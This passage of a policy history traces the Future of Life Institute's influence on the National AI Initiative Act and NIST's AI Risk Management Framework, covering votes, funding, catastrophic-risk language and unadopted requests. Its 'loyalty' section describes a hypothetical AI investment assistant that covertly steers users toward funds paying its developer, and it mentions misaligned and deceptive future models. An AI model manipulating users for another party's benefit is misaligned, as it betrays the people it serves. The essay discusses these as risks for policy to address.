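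On 1 July Representative Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered a version of H.R. 6216 as an amendment to the NDAA. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) put it in a package with dozens of other amendments. Committees vote on such packages as a whole, so the AI text probably got little debate of its own. It was a late addition to the bill. The text the House took up on 20 July, printed in the Congressional Record, refers to "four divisions" but lists five, the last being the National AI Initiative Act.

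The House passed its NDAA on 21 July by 295 votes to 125, and the Senate passed a different version two days later by 86 to 14, according to *Legislative Roundup* (2020) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Senate's version had no text matching the House's AI language, but the Senate Commerce Committee had already supported a similar idea by approving a separate bill, S. 3891. According to the Computing Research Association, that bill authorised six AI research institutes at the NSF and told NIST to set AI standards and run a national research programme. The association said it was working with allies to keep the House language in the final NDAA.

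The Senate approved the compromise on 11 December by 84 votes to 13, according to a history of the bill in the University of North Texas web archive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support* (2021) dates Trump's veto to 23 December. The Batch's *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI* reports that he wanted the bill to repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto on 28 December by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate followed on New Year's Day, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021).

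Joining H.R. 6216 to the defence bill was awkward for an organisation worried about AI arms races. The Arms Control Association judged that the law authorised the Pentagon to accelerate the "weaponization of emerging technologies", especially AI, and raised the status of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed up military use. CSET counted 16 provisions in the House and Senate versions that promoted the development or use of AI and other technologies, far more than any other type of science and technology provision. The House version did include a section on buying "ethically and responsibly developed" AI. FLI had endorsed only H.R. 6216, not the several thousand other pages, but once the two were joined, members of Congress could only vote for both or neither.

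Later defence acts have carried more AI provisions, but their documented sources are other than the institute. For fiscal year 2022, Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik won committee approval for 11 AI amendments, all recommended by the National Security Commission on AI, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Congress had created that commission in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The act for fiscal year 2026 came closer to Brown's long-term concerns. It required senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee on the evaluation, governance and risks of advanced AI and AGI, according to LawAI. Brown's recorded comment on a defence act concerns military dialogue in the one for fiscal year 2020, and it shows that he had read the act but not that he had worked on it.

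### What Congress authorised

The annual ceilings in Division E add up to about $6.35 billion, slightly less than the commonly cited figure of nearly $6.5 billion. The NSF accounts for about $4.8 billion over five years, the Energy Department for $1.15 billion and NIST for $391 million. NOAA, the weather and ocean agency, has $10 million for a single year. None of this money is reserved for safety. For example, NIST's share also covers data sets and research on computer chips.

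In July Horn offered a floor amendment with funding ceilings for fiscal year 2021 only, not the multi-year sums: $868 million for the NSF, $200 million for the Energy Department and $64 million for NIST, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendments En Bloc No. 2 Offered by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2020). The final law went back to the five-year schedule of H.R. 6216.

These ceilings could not provide money without separate appropriations, though supporters sometimes described them as if they could. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, endorsed H.R. 6216 on the grounds that it "would deliver the boost in funding" that American developers needed. H.R. 6216 told the NSF to establish a programme of AI research institutes, and in the final text, Division E, Congress added that this was "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose".

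Just after the override, The Batch noted that some of the programmes, including the institutes, would cost money that Congress had "yet to appropriate". It quoted Russell Wald, a policy director at Stanford, who was optimistic that Congress would provide the money. It is hard to establish how much Congress did provide, because it funds the NSF and NIST mainly through broad accounts that pay for many kinds of research. An increase in one of those accounts doesn't show that an agency spent more on AI, let alone on verification or control.

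### How much credit belongs to FLI

The letter shows what FLI wanted to keep in the bill, but not whether FLI put anything into it. Advocates often comment on drafts before a bill is public, and FLI may have done so here. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists FLI among the bill's endorsers on a page dated 12 March, the day the bill was introduced. FLI may have seen the text in advance, or staff may have added its name to the page after the letter arrived.

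The same page lists 15 endorsers, among them Amazon Web Services, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University. IBM, Workday and BSA, a software trade group, praised the NIST framework in their own statements, and BSA said it would "enhance public trust" in AI. The framework would almost certainly have had strong support without FLI, because companies had good reasons to like voluntary guidance from an agency that can't fine them.

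Much of the bill also had older or better-connected sources, such as the computing researchers' roadmap. Inside Global Tech notes that many of the defence act's AI provisions built on earlier bills from the same Congress. The National Security Commission on AI had official standing that FLI lacked, and two sets of its recommendations were in the same package of amendments as Horn's. When the bill passed, Johnson and Lucas thanked several congressional committees and "the dozens of stakeholders who advised us", but didn't name the stakeholders (House Science Committee, *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative*, 2020).

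FLI stood out most in supporting the ethics statements, which none of the endorsements quoted on the committee's page mentions. Congress cut back that provision more than any other. A single letter is weak evidence about influence, but the pattern is consistent with a small organisation that got what it wanted when large companies wanted the same thing, but not when it had few visible allies.

FLI most plausibly influenced the Act in the nine months after the letter, when negotiators could have cut the framework or the Energy Department's safety clause as they cut the ethics requirement. FLI said it advocated for the Act throughout 2020, and a member's aide deciding what to defend may have found it useful that a group outside industry cared about those provisions. FLI probably made a small difference in this way. No draft, email or account from the staff who wrote the final text has been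 found that shows it made a larger one.

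## Catastrophic risk in the NIST framework

The National AI Initiative Act gave NIST two years to write its AI risk framework, and on 29 July 2021 NIST asked the public what should go in it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) submitted ten comments in its *Response to the request for Information* and listed Brown as its contact. FLI also filed the comments on NIST's template, where Brown is listed as the responder on the first five (Brown, 2021).

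FLI asked NIST to cover "catastrophic and existential risks" and warned that some powerful but misaligned systems might endanger human life as a whole. It was much more open about these risks than in its 2020 letter to Congress, which hadn't mentioned human extinction.

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness, and 72 outcomes that an organisation can aim for, grouped under four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (understand a system and its setting), Measure (test and track it) and Manage (decide what to do about the risks). FLI got one sentence on catastrophic risk and weaker versions of several other requests. The framework contains nothing on loyalty,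 which FLI had pressed more persistently than any idea except catastrophic risk.

### Rare harms and harms that add up

FLI thought that organisations were bad at judging effects that are unlikely, slow or spread across a whole society. One of its examples was a self-driving car with a fault that appears only in conditions its makers never modelled. The fault might almost never affect any one driver, but it would occur regularly in a country full of such cars. Another example was a social media algorithm that recommends polarising content. FLI argued that even if this harmed only 0.1% of users, the result could be "a societal-wide consequence".

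If the algorithm had 200 million users, for example, harming 0.1% of them would mean harming 200,000 people. A company that first tested it on 1,000 people would expect to harm one of them, but there is about a 37% chance that it would harm none (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). So the company could test the algorithm honestly, find no problem, and still harm 200,000 people after releasing it.

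In comments on NIST's first draft in 2022, the Future of Life Institute split catastrophic risks into six types for testers to look for. "Accumulated" risk, for instance, comes from small harms that build up into a major one. "Accrued" risk comes from an event that is unlikely in the short term but becomes likely over a long enough period. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening within 30 years. "Correlation" risk comes from many copies of a system making the same mistake at once, which a test of a single copy would miss.

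The final framework can cover these risks but gives no method for finding them. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and severity, so a rare catastrophe can count as a large risk. It includes harm to society and the planet as well as to the organisation. But NIST asks for the likelihood and size of "each identified impact" separately, and doesn't explain how to add up small harms across millions of users. It gives testers no list like FLI's to work through, though it does mention two of FLI's other types of risk in substance: latent risks that may grow as a system changes, and attacks that use inputs designed to fool a system.

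The sentence on catastrophic risk is stronger than one might expect from voluntary guidance. If a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, NIST tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks well enough. FLI had asked for clear guidance on when to stop, and this instruction is at least clear.

The framework's weakness is that it lets each organisation decide which risks are unacceptable. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a company that considers a 1% chance of disaster tolerable can follow every step and still proceed. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had proposed a category of applications and techniques that would be unacceptable whatever a company did to reduce the risk. Its candidates included AI-powered hacking tools and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself.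 NIST didn't adopt the category. About a year after the framework's release, FLI was still asking for "minimum criteria for unacceptable risks" in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI NIST-2023-0009-0001) Related to NIST's Assignments*.

### A passage that came and went

An early version had come closer to what FLI wanted. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (13 December 2021) listed evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of a challenge unique to AI. It also recommended managing "the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" and ensuring the alignment of ever more powerful systems. FLI had used almost exactly these words in its first comment a few months earlier, though NIST left out "existential".

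This is the best evidence that FLI influenced the framework. Several groups could have raised the same concern independently, but they probably wouldn't have written the same two sentences. Unless someone else sent NIST the same text, NIST must have taken the passage from FLI.

In a letter of 25 January, the Future of Life Institute (2022) thanked NIST for the passage. Brown, by then Director for US and International Policy, was one of four signers, though the contact was now his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez.

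NIST dropped the passage from the next version. Researchers at UC Berkeley told NIST that the first full draft had no clear equivalent, although it did mention large-scale harm to the financial system and risks that might grow over time. FLI asked NIST to put catastrophic risk back in version 1.0. NIST did so in the sentence about stopping development, but didn't restore the words on aggregate risk or alignment.

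FLI's phrase may survive in part in the final summary, where NIST says that AI risks can be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, "systemic or localized", and large or small in their impact. FLI had used one description from each pair to single out the risks it thought organisations neglect. With the opposites added, the list covers every possible risk and gives readers no reason to pay special attention to any of them.

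It is much harder to say who got the word "catastrophic" into version 1.0, because FLI had plenty of company by then:

- The Berkeley researchers commented at every stage, starting in September 2021, according to the letter on the second draft from UC Berkeley. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, also wrote a long guide to catastrophic AI risks for use with the framework.
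- Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked for more emphasis on low-probability risks.
- The think tank behind the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* wanted the same and pointed to COVID-19 as a warning.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed counting consequences for society, and not just for the organisation, in the formula for risk. Brown had been an adviser there too, so this request may not have been independent of FLI's.

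### Systems without a fixed use

Risk assessors usually begin by asking what a product is for. In the European Commission's proposed AI law, published in April 2021, for example, whether a system counted as high-risk depended heavily on its use. FLI objected that developers of general-purpose systems can't know every way their systems will be used, especially if they release them openly for anyone to adapt. It wanted NIST to design the framework so that "use" would not be "a variable that demands certainty" in calculating risk.

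FLI raised this point early. It cited a Stanford report, published just that August, on "foundation models", which are large models that other developers build on. ChatGPT came out more than a year later, and people soon used it for purposes from homework to legal research.

NIST's framework only partly accounts for AI systems without a known purpose. NIST calls it "use-case agnostic", admits that developers often won't know how people will use their systems, and tells organisations to anticipate risks from unintended uses. But many of the framework's outcomes depend on knowing a system's purpose. Organisations are supposed to document the system's intended purposes, specify its "targeted application scope" and estimate the likelihood of harm partly from "expected use". The developer of a general-purpose model could only do this by guessing.

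FLI had more success with "knowledge limits", the principle that a system should detect when a task is outside what its designers intended or when its answers are unreliable. Under the framework, organisations should document these limits and show that a system can "fail safely" beyond them. But NIST had developed the principle itself, and FLI had only encouraged NIST to go further. FLI also asked for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but the framework doesn't include it.

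FLI also wanted "generality" on the list of trust characteristics. An assessor would measure where a system lies between narrow and general, considering abilities such as advanced planning, learning from a few examples and improving itself. More general systems would need more testing because they would be more likely to act in unexpected ways.

NIST's seven characteristics are qualities that people want in a system, such as being secure or explainable. They don't include generality, which FLI described as a warning sign. NIST didn't explain the omission, but it was sensible, because generality would have fitted better as a measure of how much scrutiny a system needs. NIST could have included it in that form but didn't. It came closest in an appendix on the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail, and in an outcome that calls for monitoring such models when developers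 build on them.

In the same appendix, NIST conceded that existing guidance couldn't deal with the risks of generative AI. It published a supplement on the subject in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. This was almost three years after FLI's request.

### Whose interests a system serves

A human lawyer or financial adviser has a legal duty to put the client first. FLI noticed that AI systems were starting to do similar work without any such duty, and it proposed "loyalty" as a principle for judging them. A system is loyal to a person to the extent that it adopts and successfully serves that person's goals and interests. It is disloyal if it appears to serve the user while really serving someone else, usually the company that made it. For example, a free investment assistant might steer people towards funds that pay its developer a commission. It could be accurate,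 secure and private, and still not deserve their trust.

The idea came partly from inside FLI, whose vice president, Anthony Aguirre, co-authored the 2020 paper on AI loyalty that FLI cited.

Complete loyalty to the user would also cause problems, because some users want help harming other people. FLI therefore allowed for systems that were loyal to several parties in different degrees, or that followed social rules such as respect for human rights law, provided they were open about whose interests they served.

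FLI raised the issue of loyalty in 2021, in January 2022 and in its comments on the first draft, where it called conflicts of interest and general-purpose AI the two significant "holes" in the framework. FLI said it was hard to see how anyone could call a system that manipulated its users trustworthy, whether or not NIST liked the word "loyalty".

NIST never took it up. The framework's closest characteristic is "accountable and transparent", which concerns how much information people can get about a system and its outputs. That might expose the commission in the example above, but it doesn't require the developer to resolve the conflict in the user's favour. The framework mentions conflicts of interest only among the people who test systems.

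### Incidents and unsettled science

FLI suggested that NIST consider running a confidential database of AI incidents. Airlines learn from crashes and near misses partly because investigators collect the reports in one place. The nonprofit Partnership on AI had already started a public database for AI. In NIST's version, companies would report failures in a standard form, and NIST would remove identifying details so that reporting didn't damage anyone's business.

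Under the framework, each organisation should identify incidents, share information about them and tell the people affected, but the framework does not set up a common database. FLI's request is still open. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. The agency's bulletin on the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists "incident information sharing" among areas for future work.

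FLI also wanted staff to have a way to report risks that their superiors ignored, such as an internal ombudsman or whistleblower protection. NIST included clear lines of responsibility and made executives answerable for decisions about risk, but left out the ombudsman and whistleblower protection.

NIST had planned the framework as a "living document" that it would update as knowledge improved, which suited Brown's idea of evergreen policy. But NIST had also said the first version might omit aspects of trustworthiness that were not "sufficiently developed", which "alarmed" FLI. Researchers often describe a problem years before anyone can measure how likely it is or knows how to fix it, and FLI thought it would be negligent to ignore such a problem if the harm could be irreversible. It suggested NIST issue alerts about possible risks, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs and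 medical devices.

Here the final text is fairly close to what FLI wanted. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. It says organisations should document the risks they can't measure and consider ways of tracking them until better methods exist. A safety team worried about deception by a future model could use this to get deception onto a company's list of risks. But NIST didn't adopt the alerts or FLI's advice to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI capabilities. It also gave itself until 2028 to complete a formal review of the framework, which is a long time for a living document about AI.

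### Voluntary guidance and binding law

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) welcomed the framework as "a global public good" and a crucial step towards a culture of identifying and reducing risks.

ACM USTPC, the US policy committee of a large society for computing professionals, agreed with the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk but worried that voluntary guidance would not be enough to create and protect trust in AI. Careful companies are the most likely to follow such guidance, while a company racing its competitors can skip whatever slows it down. NIST admits that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

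One reply is that voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly. The Foundation for American Innovation expected that insurers and courts might treat reasonable use of the framework as part of due care. A company that ignored it could then have more trouble defending itself in a lawsuit. Lawmakers can also borrow terms and procedures from such guidance. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) noted that earlier NIST frameworks had served as a basis for state and federal rules, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies.

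In 2021, FLI told NIST that organisations adopt soft law because it warns them that binding rules may follow, because they hope to persuade governments not to make binding rules, or because it benefits them directly. The second reason is a problem for FLI's own strategy, because companies that cite the framework as proof that they already manage their risks could delay the laws FLI came to want.

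FLI soon began asking for such laws. In March 2023, two months after praising the framework, it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. That October, Tegmark called for a federal AI safety agency. In 2024, after a group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy, FLI urged Congress to regulate the highest-risk systems. FLI spent much of 2025 and 2026 opposing federal preemption of state AI laws.

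These demands are consistent with FLI's praise for the framework, since a regulator that makes companies prove their systems are safe needs methods for judging the proof. FLI also continued to support funding for NIST. But it was no longer willing to let companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as NIST had.

### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 remained in place after the administration that published it left office. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the sentence about stopping development could remain in the revised version. No version 1.1 had appeared by March 2026, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026). In June, NIST still described version 1.0 as "being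 revised".

NIST has continued to add to the framework, publishing a concept note in April 2026 for a supplement on AI in critical infrastructure. The framework has kept its title, although NIST's main AI page is now called *Super intelligence* (2017), after the administration's new name for AI.

Some state laws already rely on NIST's guidance, as does the Energy Department's duty under the National AI Initiative Act. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies using high-risk systems to take the framework into account. It also offered a defence to companies that complied with the framework and had found and fixed a violation themselves. A 2025 Texas act included a similar defence, tied to NIST's supplement on generative AI.

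Both states referred to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can change what counts as careful conduct under state law without a vote by state legislators. Adding the FLI requests missing from the current version would give them some legal weight, and cutting the sentence on catastrophic risk would remove whatever weight it has.
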